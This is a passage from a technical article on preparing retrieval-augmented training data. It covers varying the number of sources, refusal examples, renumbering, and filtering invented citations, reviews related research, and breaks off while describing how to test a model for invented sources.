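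The program should draw the number of sources first and then choose which ones to keep. A programmer could easily make the mistake of deciding whether to keep each source by coin toss, which leaves four, five or six of the ten sources in about two thirds of examples. In a dataset as large as Pleias's, only about 3,000 examples would have all ten.

The data pipeline should also randomly choose the number of sources separately for each example, regardless of subject or language. If scientific questions always came with ten sources and web questions with three, the model could learn to associate scientific-sounding questions with ten sources.

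### Deciding whether the seed excerpt may go

If the program removes sources at random, the seed excerpt remains 30% of the time when three of ten sources are left, and 10% of the time when one is left. If every count from one to ten is equally likely, 45% of examples would lose the seed excerpt, or about 1.4 million in a dataset of Pleias's size. Some would still be answerable because another source contained the same fact, but many would not.

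Most one-source examples would then be unanswerable, while all ten-source examples would still have their seed, so a model could learn to refuse whenever the list is short. A developer who tested only for invented sources might mistake this for success, because a model that refuses to answer doesn't cite any sources.

To avoid this, the program chooses the number of sources and decides separately whether the question should be answerable. If it should, the program keeps the seed and fills the other places at random. If not, it removes the seed and every other source that contains the answer. A question that combines facts from two sources, like the one about the television series "24", needs both, so an answerable example must have at least two sources.

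Langlais and colleagues do not state whether they protected the seed excerpt. They found unanswerable examples too rare and had to create more, which would be odd if random dropping had already removed the seed from nearly half the data. This hints that they protected the seed or that their method rarely removed it.

When the RAFT training method removes the documents that contain the answer, it keeps the original answer as the target so that the model also memorizes facts. For a model that must answer only from its sources, the target should be a refusal instead.

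### Teaching refusal

About 5% of the Pleias data, or roughly 156,000 examples, is unanswerable because it uses mismatched queries. These examples are simple to produce and almost never lead to a false refusal, but they are easy for the model, which only has to detect that the subject is wrong.

In real use, the sources more often cover the right subject but lack the fact the user asks for, such as the reopening date of Tarn Bridge. Langlais and colleagues tested this by asking who the chess player Magnus Carlsen's wife was, with sources about his life that never mentioned her. The model gave a general account of his life instead of saying that the sources lacked the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the released models still tend to do this.

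Kirouane and Petrocheilos used 40,000 harder examples, about 20% of which contained only distractors from the same field, chosen for their similarity to the question. After training, the model refused 30.5% of unanswerable test questions, up from 1.2%, which they still call a failing grade. It also wrongly refused 3.4% of answerable questions, up from 0.4%. These 40,000 examples were only 16% of the full training mix, so refusals made up about 3% of it and the result is not a clean test of the 20% share. All the refusals in the training data used one of two fixed sentences, which gave the model little practice at explaining what was missing.

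Pleias has since raised its own share. *It's All Training* (2026), the company's report on its later synthetic dataset SYNTH, describes a pipeline in which 20% of queries call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Half of these are negative queries, and the rest are absurd or ambiguous. Pleias says it includes these queries because back-translated questions otherwise teach a model always to answer.

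A larger share of unanswerable examples should also make the model less likely to invent sources. Raising the share from 5% to 20% lowers the previous section's estimate of the chance that an answer missing from the first three sources is in the other seven from 93% to 74%. This is still high, so unanswerable examples can supplement varying the number of sources but cannot replace it.

### Shuffling and renumbering

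If the seed excerpt usually comes first, a model can learn to favour source 1 without reading the rest. Langlais and colleagues shuffled only half their examples, because a good search system also tends to put the best source first.

With this compromise, the seed would still be source 1 in about 65% of examples if it always came first before shuffling and the counts were uniform. Shuffling every example would reduce that to 29%, the average chance that a randomly placed seed comes first in lists of one to ten sources. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the passage containing the answer in a random position every time. Before training, their model's accuracy fell from 31.9% to 26.1% as that passage moved from early to late in the prompt. After training, accuracy no longer declined steadily.

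After shuffling, the program should number the remaining sources from one to k. If it keeps the old numbers, a three-source example might contain sources 2, 5 and 9. If every count from one to ten is equally likely and sources are removed at random, source 10 would appear in 55% of examples, compared with 10% after renumbering. The model would learn that high numbers are normal in short lists, which the developer wants to avoid.

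One reason to leave the gaps in the numbering is that they force the model to copy a printed number instead of guessing one. But most real systems number their sources consecutively, and a model can learn to copy numbers from those lists too. The Pleias paper does not mention renumbering.

For Pleias-Pico, an earlier 353-million-parameter RAG model, Pleias recommends labelling each source with a string of 16 characters, such as "ebea70a3502acfbd", instead of a number. The program can then delete a source without relabelling the others, and a model has no "next" label to guess. A made-up string will almost certainly match nothing in the prompt. However, the strings make prompts longer and give a small model more characters to copy correctly. A model could also still continue the list by writing a new document with a new string. The 2025 Pleias models use plain numbers.

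The program should also do any translation at this stage, because a quotation in the answer would no longer match if its source were translated afterward. Pleias translated the query into another language in 5% of its examples, and one or more of the sources in another 5%.

### Writing the answer from the sources that remain

Suppose a model reads ten sources and writes an answer that cites one of them, and the program then keeps three of the sources at random. The cited source is missing from 70% of such examples. If the number of sources kept is instead drawn uniformly from one to ten, the cited source is missing from 45% of examples, and an answer that cites two different sources loses at least one of them 63% of the time.

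These examples are worse than ordinary fixed-count data because they lower the loss when the model cites a document it cannot see, whereas fixed-count data only fails to penalise the model for citing without checking. They do this in short lists, where the developer is trying to prevent invention. Renumbering makes the damage harder to notice, because an old citation of source 3 may now point to a real but unrelated document, and a check on the number alone will pass it.

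Protecting the seed excerpt is not enough to prevent this, because an answer can cite another useful source, and a Pleias-style analysis may discuss several distractors by number before the answer. The safe approach is to fix the sources, their order and their numbers first, and then give the teacher model (the model that writes the training responses) exactly the prompt that the trained model will get.

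Langlais and colleagues describe dropping sources before they describe generating the reasoning and answers, so they probably worked in that order. They never state it as a rule, so someone copying the recipe could miss it. A developer who already has a ten-source dataset is especially likely to delete sources from the finished examples instead, because that takes a few lines of code, while generating new answers takes a lot of computation.

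Adding sources after the answer is written is much safer than removing them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave their teacher model only the passage containing the answer. After it had answered, they added two to five distractors, shuffled and numbered the passages, and added a citation with the correct passage number. The answerable examples had three to six sources, and the cited passage was always among them. An audit found 3 wrong citations in 30,903 answers.

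With this method, an added distractor may contain the answer or contradict it. To reduce this risk, Kirouane and Petrocheilos skipped the highest-ranked search results and removed near-copies of the right passage when selecting distractors. Every answer also cites exactly one source, and the teacher cannot analyse distractors it has never seen. That may be acceptable for short factual answers, but training a model to compare sources requires a teacher that reads the final list.

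### What missing context does to a model

An experiment on pretraining supports the general rule. To save computation, developers usually join their training documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of equal length. A cut can separate a statement from the text that justifies it. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*) give the example of a summary that mentions "Monday morning" when the cut has removed the part of the article with the date. The model must then predict words it can't derive from the text it sees. They argue that this teaches the model to ignore its context and make things up, even when the relevant text is later available.

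To test this, they trained pairs of models on the same data. They cut documents in the usual way for one model in each pair, and for the other they packed whole documents together and cut only those longer than the context. The models trained on ordinary text had 13 billion parameters, and those trained on computer code had 7 billion.

Code provides the closest parallel to an invented source, because a program can refer to a name that nobody has defined, and software can detect this without human judgement. The share of generated programs with such an error fell from 9.52% to 3.97% on one set of programming problems and from 5.10% to 2.41% on another. With a 2,048-token context, the text models also improved from 45.62% to 51.03% at following passages that contradicted what they had memorised. At the same length, faithfulness in summaries improved clearly on one news dataset but did not change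 significantly on another.

When asked for a three-sentence summary at the shorter context length, the model trained on documents cut in the usual way wrote 4.89 sentences on average, while the model trained on whole documents wrote 3.13.

Ding and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical case in which later symbols depend on the first one. A model that never sees the first symbol together with the rest remains worse at predicting complete sequences, even with unlimited training data. A RAG developer can't expect three million examples to correct an error that many of them contain.

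The experiment did not use RAG or numbered citations, and the cuts fell wherever a piece ended. Removing a cited source is a more direct fault because the answer cites the missing text. I expect it to do at least as much harm, but Ding and colleagues did not measure that.

Their work also shows a second way to lose sources. If the training software joins finished RAG examples and cuts them every 4,096 tokens, an example of 3,000 tokens has about a 73% chance of being cut. The second piece may then contain an answer whose sources are in the first. The developer can prevent this by packing only whole examples into each training sequence. This added less than 0.01% more sequences in the pretraining experiment, but it would add more here, because two examples of 3,000 tokens do not fit in one 4,096-token context.

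The Pleias paper does not describe how the developers packed their data. If they used the usual cuts, removing sources would also have left fewer broken examples, because shorter examples are cut less often. This could account for part of the improvement they saw.

### Filtering out invented citations

The teacher model can invent sources too, so the finished examples need checking. Software can verify that every source number in the analysis and the answer lies between 1 and k, the number of sources in the example, which catches a citation of source 7 when there are only three. It can also verify that every quotation appears in the source cited for it, which catches citations that point to the wrong document.

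Pleias generated 4,000 examples with a large Gemma model. Pleias then extracted the quotations, matched them with their sources, and removed examples with hallucinated citations or bad formatting. It fine-tuned a smaller Gemma model on this cleaned set and used it to write responses for all three million examples. Langlais and colleagues applied "some of" their filters to the full set, but don't say how many examples they removed.

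The small set deserves the most attention because the teacher model learns to imitate it. The number of sources needs to vary there too. Pleias chose its 4,000 examples at random, so if the source counts were uniformly distributed, it would have had about 400 examples for each count. If every example in the small set had ten sources, the teacher might learn the failure that the larger dataset is meant to prevent, and pass it on. Even a 1% error rate would put about 31,000 faulty examples into a dataset the size of Pleias's.

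A strict quotation check will discard some good examples over a changed comma or a missing word, but the loss is usually acceptable. In its announcement of the later dataset, *SYNTH* (2025), Pleias reports that dropping poor reasoning traces generally improved performance even though it left less data.

Filtering can also change how many examples there are for each number of sources. The teacher has more chances to make a mistake in a ten-source example than in a one-source example, so the filter may remove more of the examples with many sources. After filtering, the developer should recount the examples for each number of sources and generate more where there are too few.

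Refusals are harder to check automatically. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a model to judge their refusals, it marked 20.4% as wrong. But it also marked 23.5% as wrong in cases where they had definitely removed the passage containing the answer, so that refusing was correct. Most of the apparent errors therefore came from the judge, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that the real error rate is near 5%.

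### One example from start to finish

In the example of the fictional town of Eskerby, the program picks an excerpt from a council notice at random: "The council closed Tarn Bridge in March 2019 after an inspector found cracks in two piers." From this, a model writes the question "Why did the council close Tarn Bridge?" A BM25 search returns ten excerpts, and the program draws three as the number of excerpts to include. It marks the example as answerable, keeps the seed excerpt, picks two others at random and shuffles the three.

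| Search rank | Content of the excerpt | Place in the finished example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Council notice about the closure of Tarn Bridge (seed) | Source 2 |
| 2 | Cost of the repairs | Removed |
| 3 | History of the bridge | Removed |
| 4 | Closure of Mill Bridge for resurfacing | Source 3 |
| 5 | Reader's letter about the detour | Removed |
| 6 | Cycle route across Tarn Bridge | Source 1 |
| 7 | Inspector's report on the cracks | Removed |
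| 8 | Closure of the town library | Removed |
| 9 | Bus timetable | Removed |
| 10 | Council minutes about parking | Removed |

The program writes the question and the three sources into the prompt, closes the list with an end marker, and sends the prompt to the teacher model. The teacher writes that source 1 describes a cycle route, source 2 gives the reason for the closure, and source 3 concerns a different bridge. It answers that the council closed the bridge because an inspector had found cracks in two piers, and it cites source 2, quoting "after an inspector found cracks in two piers". The checking software finds no source number above 3 and finds the quotation in source 2, so the example is ready for training.

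If the teacher had answered before the program removed any sources, it would probably have cited the council notice as source 1 and the inspector's report as source 7. In the finished example, source 1 is about a cycle route and source 7 does not exist. The training target would then contain the same kind of error as the invented newspaper quotation about the bridge reopening.

The same search can also produce a refusal example. The program removes both the council notice and the inspector's report, because each explains the closure, and keeps the excerpts about Mill Bridge, the cycle route and the bus timetable. The teacher should then reply that the sources do not give the reason. The remaining excerpts are close to the subject, so this example is more useful than one with a random query.

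### Whether Pleias kept the method

Pleias's later publications are consistent with a varying number of sources per example but do not confirm it. The SYNTH announcement of November 2025 describes RAG examples with up to ten sources. *It's All Training* repeats that limit in September 2026, and the pipeline now finds passages by similarity of meaning instead of BM25. "Up to ten" could equally mean that Pleias deliberately varied the number from one to ten or that the search stops at ten and usually finds that many.

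Full lists of long passages probably have to be rare, because the SYNTH models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, half the earlier length. Ten passages would average fewer than 205 tokens each, even if they left no room for the question, reasoning or answer.

The model card for Pleias' *Baguettotron*, a 321-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH, describes its RAG training as a continuation of the work on the Pleias-RAG models. The card shows a prompt with two numbered sources but does not state how many sources the training examples had. Neither does the page for Pleias-SLM-RAG, the small server that retrieves three sources by default and uses a model Pleias identifies as a fine-tuned version of Baguettotron. Because SYNTH is public, counting the sources in its RAG examples could answer part of the question.

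## What training experiments show about fixed and varying counts

Pleias never published a comparison between a model trained on a fixed number of sources and one trained on a varying number. Other researchers have trained models on different source counts, mostly to get more correct answers. In the experiment closest to the Pleias case, the model that did best had received the same large number of sources in every training example, and it still did best when tested with far fewer.

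All of these researchers scored the final answer, and none counted invented sources. Several used *exact match*, which gives a point only if the answer matches an accepted one, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. A model that gives the right date gets the point even if it made up a newspaper report to support it. The experiments can therefore test the claim that Pleias's early model lost its ability to handle short lists, but not the more tentative claim that it made up the missing sources.

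### Training on few sources and testing on many

*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder, a model with two parts. The encoder processes each source separately, together with the question, and the decoder then uses all the encoded sources at once to generate a short answer. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of sources, so the model can use 100 of them.

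Training on 100 sources still took a lot of computation, so Izacard and Grave tried training models on fewer sources and testing them on 100. They also trained each of these models for 1,000 more steps on 100 sources, a tenth as many steps as in the original training. The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries, and TriviaQA, which contains quiz questions.

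| Test | Trained on 5 sources | Trained on 10 | Trained on 25 | Trained on 50 | Trained on 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.8 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 45.7 | 46.5 |
| Natural Questions, after 1,000 further steps | 45.0 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 | – |
| TriviaQA | 58.1 | 61.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| TriviaQA, after 1,000 further steps | 64.2 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 | – |

A large mismatch between training and test counts reduced accuracy much more than a moderate one. Training on five sources lowered the Natural Questions score by 8.7 points, while training on 25 lowered it by only 1.2. The short extra training then recovered most of the loss. A developer who already has a fixed-count model might therefore be able to repair it with a little more training on other counts, though Izacard and Grave measured only accuracy and tested only moves to another fixed count.

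In this experiment, the model was given more sources than it was trained on, whereas Pleias had trouble when the list got shorter. The experiment also changes the quality of the sources along with their number. A search system puts its best results first, so the top five sources contain a larger share of useful text than the top 100. The model trained on five therefore had less practice at ignoring distractors as well as at handling long lists.

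### The number of sources and the share that help

In *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) varied the total number of retrieved texts independently of the share that contained the answer, in both training and testing. To do this, they sorted the texts into those that contained the answer and distractors. They used the same design with a 2020-era base model.

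The share of training sources that contained the answer mattered more than the number of sources. Two models trained on ten sources per question from Natural Questions, one with a single source containing the answer and the other with three. When a test question came with one source containing the answer among ten, the first model scored 69.8 and the second 53.9. With one among 60, they scored 45.5 and 10.6. The number of training sources cannot explain these differences because it was the same for both models.

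The full results also include tests that change the number of documents in the direction that troubled Pleias. In the TriviaQA experiments below, exactly one source for each question contained the answer, and the rest were distractors.

| Sources in training | Tested with 10 | Tested with 25 | Tested with 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.9 | 58.5 | 45.7 |
| 25 | 70.4 | 60.1 | 49.8 |
| 60 | 70.1 | 61.9 | 53.9 |

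Scores varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 1.5 to 3.5 points, so the small differences in the first column are not meaningful. The model trained on 60 sources lost essentially no accuracy when tested with ten, while the model trained on ten lost about eight points when tested with 60. On Natural Questions, however, the model trained on 60 lost about four points when tested with ten, and the one trained on 25 lost none.

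In another set of tests, a shorter list did more harm. Akimoto and colleagues changed the total number of sources but kept the answer in half of them. A model trained on 20 sources scored 83.6 when tested with two, while a model trained on two scored 90.8. But the number of sources containing the answer had also fallen for the first model, from ten in training to one in the test. The drop almost disappears on TriviaQA when that number stays at one, so the model had probably come to rely on seeing the answer several times, with the length of the list a minor factor.

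Akimoto and colleagues traced part of the effect of the share of answer-bearing sources in training to attention, the mechanism by which the decoder gives more weight to some parts of its input than others. They tested models on 60 sources, three of which contained the answer. At the ninth of the decoder's twelve layers, the model trained with one answer-bearing source in ten put 21.8% of its attention on those three sources, compared with 11.3% for the model trained with three in ten. Training with a higher share of distractors had made the first model more selective. When the researchers forced the models to divide their attention in the same ratio, the models' scores moved closer together.

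Fusion-in-Decoder may be less affected by a change in source count than the models now used for RAG. It encodes each source the same way whether there are three or a hundred. The sources have no numbers, and their order doesn't affect the answer, so the model can't learn that a seventh source always follows the sixth. The count affects only the decoder, which has to spread its attention over more text. Most current language models process the prompt as one sequence in which every token has a position, and they can learn that a list has ten numbered items. These results may therefore underestimate how much the count matters for a model like Pleias's.

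### What mixed training achieved

Akimoto and colleagues also trained models on mixtures, the closest their work comes to varying-count training. They gave every question ten sources but randomly varied how many contained the answer. These are the results on Natural Questions.

| Answer-bearing sources in training, out of ten | Tested with 1 | Tested with 2 | Tested with 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
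| 1 | 69.8 | 82.9 | 88.6 | 80.4 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 85.5 | 92.2 | 80.9 |
| 3 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 93.0 | 76.8 |
| 1 or 2 | 69.7 | 83.9 | 89.6 | 81.1 |
| 1 or 3 | 69.1 | 84.0 | 90.0 | 81.0 |
| 2 or 3 | 62.3 | 85.2 | 92.5 | 80.0 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 68.3 | 84.6 | 90.7 | 81.2 |

Each model did best, or within a fraction of a point of the best, on the mixture it had trained on. The model trained on all three settings had the highest average, but it beat the best single-setting model by only 0.3 points. On TriviaQA it scored 89.7, while a model trained only on the hardest setting, where two of the 25 sources contained the answer, scored 90.6.

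Mixing seems to prevent poor results more than it improves the best ones. The fully mixed model never came first in an individual test, but it was never more than 2.3 points behind the model trained for that test. The model trained only on three answer-bearing sources was 15.9 points behind in its worst case. Mixing is therefore useful mainly when a developer doesn't know exactly what the prompts will look like.

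The table also makes it harder to interpret what Pleias did. If a developer varies the number of sources from one to ten but always includes exactly one that contains the answer, the share of useful sources also varies, from 100% down to 10%. Any improvement could come from varying the share rather than the count. To separate the two effects, a developer could keep the share constant by adding more sources that contain the answer as the list grows.

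### Distractors, and answers that quote absent documents

In *RAFT* (retrieval augmented fine-tuning), Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, an ordinary language model that reads all its sources in one sequence. The method prepares a model to answer questions about a known collection of documents, such as a company's manuals. Each training example normally includes a document that contains the answer and several distractors that don't. The response gives the reasoning that leads to the answer, with word-for-word quotations.

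Zhang and colleagues tested how many distractors to include in training by giving each of several models a different fixed number, then varying the number of documents at test time. Models trained on only the document containing the answer did poorly. The best total number of training documents per question was four for Natural Questions, three for TriviaQA and two for HotpotQA. The researchers report that training with distractors also kept performance steadier as the number of test documents changed.

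No model in this experiment was trained on varying numbers of sources, so the result doesn't show that varying the number helps, though people sometimes take it as support for doing so. If anything, it counts slightly against the Pleias account, since models trained on a fixed number handled other numbers. It is better evidence for including distractors than for varying their number.

A model trained with a fixed count of zero documents can do worse when it receives documents. In the same work, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions and answers alone, then tested it with and without retrieval. With retrieved documents, its accuracy fell from 86.56% to 60.29% on questions about the TensorFlow Hub software library and from 61.06% to 42.59% on the Hugging Face library, but rose from 59.7% to 71.6% on medical questions. The RAFT model, which had trained with documents, scored 86.86%,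 74.00% and 73.30% on the same three tests.

In RAFT, Zhang and colleagues remove the document containing the answer from some training examples but keep the original response, which bears directly on invented sources. The best share of examples that kept the document ranged from 40% to 100% across datasets. They mainly use a share of 80% to illustrate the benefit of removing the document from some examples.

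But the original response quotes the removed document. One of their examples asks in which city a hotel company has its head office, and the response quotes a sentence that places the Oberoi Group's head office in Delhi. If the pipeline removes that document and keeps the response, the example trains the model to quote a text that isn't in the prompt. With an 80% share, one example in five would have this fault.

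The quotation might be accurate, because RAFT tests its models on the same collection they trained on, and a model can memorise a sentence from it. But the document would still be an invented source. Zhang and colleagues did not check how often this happened, and their scoring method would count it as a success. A change to the training data can improve accuracy and also encourage invented sources, so a developer can't use accuracy to measure how often a model invents them.

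### The closest test

In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) noted that the number of sources varies in real systems and asked how to train a model to cope with this. They fine-tuned five versions of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters and room for about 40 of their short sources. They trained three versions on a fixed number of sources (10, 20 or 40) and two on a varying number (0 to 40 or 20 to 40).

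The version trained on a fixed 40 sources answered Natural Questions most accurately at every source count tested, from about 5 to 40. With ten sources, it beat even the version trained on ten. All the scores lay between roughly 56% and 61%, so its advantage was modest and no version's accuracy fell sharply on short lists. The drop from 40 sources to five is also proportionally larger than the drop from ten to three in the Eskerby example.

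This agrees with the TriviaQA results from Akimoto and colleagues, where the model trained on 60 sources performed well at every list length. A long list gives a model more practice at finding useful text among distractors, and that skill carries over to shorter lists. On this evidence, it makes sense for a developer who wants short, correct answers to train with as many sources as will fit.

This result doesn't show that variation itself is harmful. If the 0-to-40 version drew its counts evenly, it trained on an average of 20 sources per question and half as many distractors as the best-performing version. A fairer comparison would be with the version trained on a fixed 20, which had the same average. Jin and colleagues name only the best-performing version in their discussion and do not compare the 0-to-40 and fixed-20 versions.

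Short lists may also have taught the model to guess. The search system that Jin and colleagues used found the answer in its top 40 results for 90% of the questions. It must have found the answer less often in the top one or two, and with no sources at all the model had to answer from memory. The training target was the correct answer in every case. Varying the count in this way trains a model to guess when the list is short, unless the developer keeps the source with the answer in the list or changes the target to a refusal when the answer is missing.

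Jin and colleagues found that varying the training data in other ways helped, so their result on the number of sources is an exception and not a general case against varied data. Models trained on a mixture of four datasets did better on HotpotQA, which was not among the four, than models trained on any one of them. Models trained on the results of two different search methods performed best with other search methods.

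### How both results could be right

The two groups of developers trained very different models. Pleias has not published the details of its early tests, so its figures below describe the released versions.

| | Pleias | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 350 million or 1.2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
| Training examples | About 3.1 million, used almost twice | 50,000 in the standard recipe, used four times |
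| Fixed count | Unstated, probably ten | 10, 20 or 40 |
| Response | Analysis of the sources, then an answer with numbered quotations | A short answer |
| Evidence | The developers' remark about early tests | Accuracy on Natural Questions |

The experiment by Jin and colleagues could hardly have produced the failure that Pleias described, even if fixed-count training does cause it, probably mainly because of the form of the response. They told the model to give only the answer and cut it off after 32 tokens, so it didn't write source numbers and couldn't cite source 7 from a list of three. It was also unlikely to continue the list, because the question came after the sources and the prompt ended with the word "Answer". An unfamiliar length could still have caused trouble, but nothing in a short answer would grow with the number of sources.

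In another experiment in the same study, Jin and colleagues trained models to explain which documents were relevant before answering, and allowed them 256 tokens. They kept their standard settings, including 40 documents per example. In one sample, the model picks out document 2 from a list of 40, quotes its statement that Humphry Davy discovered nine elements, and answers correctly. These models were more accurate than those trained without explanations, including on shorter lists.

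Here the model refers to sources by number, as Pleias's models do, and a fixed count of 40 did not ruin its answers. This is better evidence against a general loss of ability than the experiment with five versions, although no model was trained on varying counts for comparison. The researchers could have counted how often the model cited a missing document, such as document 27 when it had only five, but they reported only accuracy. The training explanations may also have helped protect the model against inventing documents by showing it an alternative. Jin and colleagues had a larger model write them, and told it to rely on its own knowledge, without referring to the documents, if none of them fitted the answer.

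The metric could hide the failure too, because accuracy would fall only if the inventions led the model to a wrong answer.

The amount of training is a less convincing explanation. Pleias's models went through about six million examples during mid-training, counting repeats, about 30 times as many as in the standard recipe of Jin and colleagues. More training on one count could make a model worse at handling other counts. But when Jin and colleagues increased their data from 5,000 examples to 200,000, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62.8% with ten sources and from 55.8% to 59.8% with 40. If longer training had made the models worse at using shorter lists, accuracy with ten sources should have fallen, or at least risen much less than accuracy with 40. Even the largest of these runs had only about an eighth as many examples as Pleias's, counting repeats, so this harm could still appear with more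 training.

### Whether stronger models need the extra care

Model size is the most obvious difference, and Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on it in *Revisiting Robust RAG*. They tested whether elaborate training models to handle bad search results still helps as models improve. They compared several ways of choosing the document in each training example, including using a document that contained the answer, the top search result, or a random search result.

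The choice of method mattered less for the newer model. On TriviaQA, the best of four methods beat the worst by 7.4 points with Llama 2 7B and by 2.5 points with Llama 3 8B. The two models are almost the same size, so better pretraining is a more likely explanation than the number of parameters. Ding, Tao and colleagues also found that Llama 3 was better calibrated before any RAG training. It was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, while Llama 2 was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

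One of their comparisons concerns the number of sources, although they didn't present it that way. They trained some models on one document per question and others on three, then tested them all with five. The table gives exact-match scores averaged over four datasets.

| Training documents | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One containing the answer | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| Three containing the answer | 42.0 | 45.5 |
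| One picked at random from the search results | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Three picked at random from the search results | 43.8 | 47.0 |

Moving the training count closer to the test count added 2.7 points for the older model with either kind of document, but took away 0.5 or 1.3 points for the newer one. This experiment compares fixed counts, and the list of documents is again longer in use than in training. Still, the result suggests that a well-trained base model can handle a number of documents it was not trained on.

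Within the Qwen2.5 family, the gap between the best and worst of the four methods was clearly larger only for the smallest model. On Natural Questions, the gap was 3.1 points for that model, which has half a billion parameters, and between 0.7 and 1.1 points for the five larger models, which have 1.5 billion to 72 billion. Other families follow this pattern less closely, since the gap was 2.3 points for Llama 3 70B.

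The smaller Pleias model is closer in size to the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, for which details of the training data made a difference. The larger Pleias model is closer to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, for which those details made little difference. Langlais and colleagues do not identify which size failed, so these similarities cannot settle the question. The Qwen comparison also concerns which documents the models trained on, not how many.

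Jin and colleagues give good reason to doubt that fixed-count training damages every model on short lists, but little reason to doubt that it damaged a small, heavily specialised model that had to analyse and quote numbered sources. For a developer building that kind of model, a fixed count is riskier than a varying one. Scores in the five-version experiment differed by only about five points, so varying the count lowered accuracy by at most a few points, and some of that drop may have come from training on fewer distractors.

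### Matching the count to the product

Some developers choose a fixed count. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025), the researchers fine-tuned small versions of Qwen2.5 on 2,000 synthetic queries about medical conditions. Every example had five retrieved pages, followed by a larger model's reasoning and answer. The researchers joined all of this into one stream of text and trained the models to predict the next token. If the loss covered the retrieved pages, the models also learned that a fifth page always follows the fourth.

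*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), which uses questions from the US licensing exam for nuclear reactor operators, describes RAFT models trained on prompts meant to have the same distribution as the test prompts. Every training question came with the top four excerpts, limited to 7,000 characters in total, in the same layout as in the test. The mixed-training results of Akimoto and colleagues would support this approach for a product that never changes, but few products stay that constant, because engineers change retrieval settings and filters shorten some lists of excerpts.

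The reactor study also has a mismatch that the right number of sources does not fix. A model wrote the target explanations after reading excerpts found by one search method, but the training prompts contained excerpts found by another. An explanation can therefore rely on an excerpt that is missing from the prompt. The model being trained would then learn to use absent sources, even though every prompt had the same layout and source limit as the test. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch as a possible reason for their results but did not test it separately.

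## How to test a model for invented sources

None of the training experiments counted invented sources, so developers have to test for them separately. The standard benchmarks are unsuitable because each supplies the same number of sources with every question. A better test asks the same question with different numbers of sources and checks every citation against the prompt.

### Why common benchmarks miss the failure

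HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA supply ten sources per question. A model trained on exactly ten sources per question would pass a test on these datasets even if it never checked whether a source exists, because every source number it learned to cite matches a source it was given.

Langlais and colleagues evaluated the Pleias models on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA and 12,557 from 2WikiMultiHopQA. Another model compared each final answer with the reference answer. On HotpotQA, the Pleias models did about as well as the best available models with four to eight billion parameters. A model trained only on examples with ten sources each might have done equally well.

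According to Pleias, the benchmarks also tested only the "trivial" mode, in which the model answers straight after analysing the question and skips the separate source analysis. An invented description of source 7 would be most likely to appear in that analysis.

The third benchmark, MuSiQue, supplies twenty sources, twice the maximum in the Pleias training data, so it tests longer lists, while the reported failure occurs with shorter ones. In occ-ai's published results, the larger Pleias model scored 48.5 on HotpotQA and 15.0 on MuSiQue, a fall of 69%. The scores of the five other models in the same table fell by 36% to 50%. The unfamiliar number of sources could explain the steeper fall, but Savkin and colleagues say the model is weak on such questions because it was trained on too few that combine several facts. MuSiQue's questions are also harder, so the cause can't be determined from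 these scores.

Langlais and colleagues published their models' benchmark answers, so anyone could check them for invented sources, though only at ten and twenty sources.

### The test set that Pleias built

Pleias had a more suitable test. Langlais and colleagues wrote a small set of prompts covering ordinary factual questions, questions the sources could not answer, mixed languages, and varying numbers of sources "to assess propensity for hallucination". They used it throughout development and added cases when they found new kinds of failure.

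One of the printed cases has three short sources about a county tax office. When asked for the opening hours, the model cites source 3 and copies it word for word. This is a correct answer from a short list of sources, but Langlais and colleagues include it to show that the model had learned to answer concisely. They do not report how many prompts the set contained, which numbers of sources they tried, or how often any version of the model invented a source.

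### Changing only the number of sources

For a model trained on up to ten sources, a tester could collect 300 questions and run each one with every number of sources from zero to twelve. Except at zero, every run of a question includes the same source containing the answer, and only the number of distractors changes. Each longer list should include all the sources from the shorter ones, so that swapping one distractor for another cannot be the reason an answer changes.

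When a prompt contains no sources, the model should refuse to answer, and any citation it gives is invented. Questions about fictional places such as Eskerby are useful for this test because the model cannot know the answers from memory. Tests with eleven and twelve sources show how the model behaves just above the training maximum. If the product might send twenty sources, the test should include twenty too.

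The tester should then repeat the test with another distractor in place of the source that contains the answer, since the model may invent sources much more often when the answer is missing. occ-ai reports that on an unanswerable version of MuSiQue, the larger Pleias model refused only 21.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the smaller OCC-RAG model. Nobody has reported what the Pleias model cited when it answered anyway.

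The distractors should come from the product's own search system. When Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors in *More Documents, Same Length*, adding more of them improved the larger models' scores on MuSiQue but lowered scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The position of the answer also matters, because if the answer is always in source 1, a model that cites source 1 every time will pass. The tester can put the answer near the start of the list for a third of the questions, near the middle for another third and near the end for the rest, and keep each answer in roughly the same relative place as the list grows.

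The prompt should have the same layout as in the product and should not state the wrong number of sources. Levy and colleagues print a prompt that gives the number of documents as 20, and they report using it however many documents they supplied. They may have changed the number to match, but a tester who forgot to change it would encourage the model to describe missing documents.

The tester also needs the raw output, including any reasoning. The Pleias software library cleans the answer and reformats its citations, which may hide errors. For its newer RAG server, Pleias provides a way to test with sources supplied directly, without the search step.

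The table shows what to record for each response. The examples assume the three sources about Tarn Bridge.

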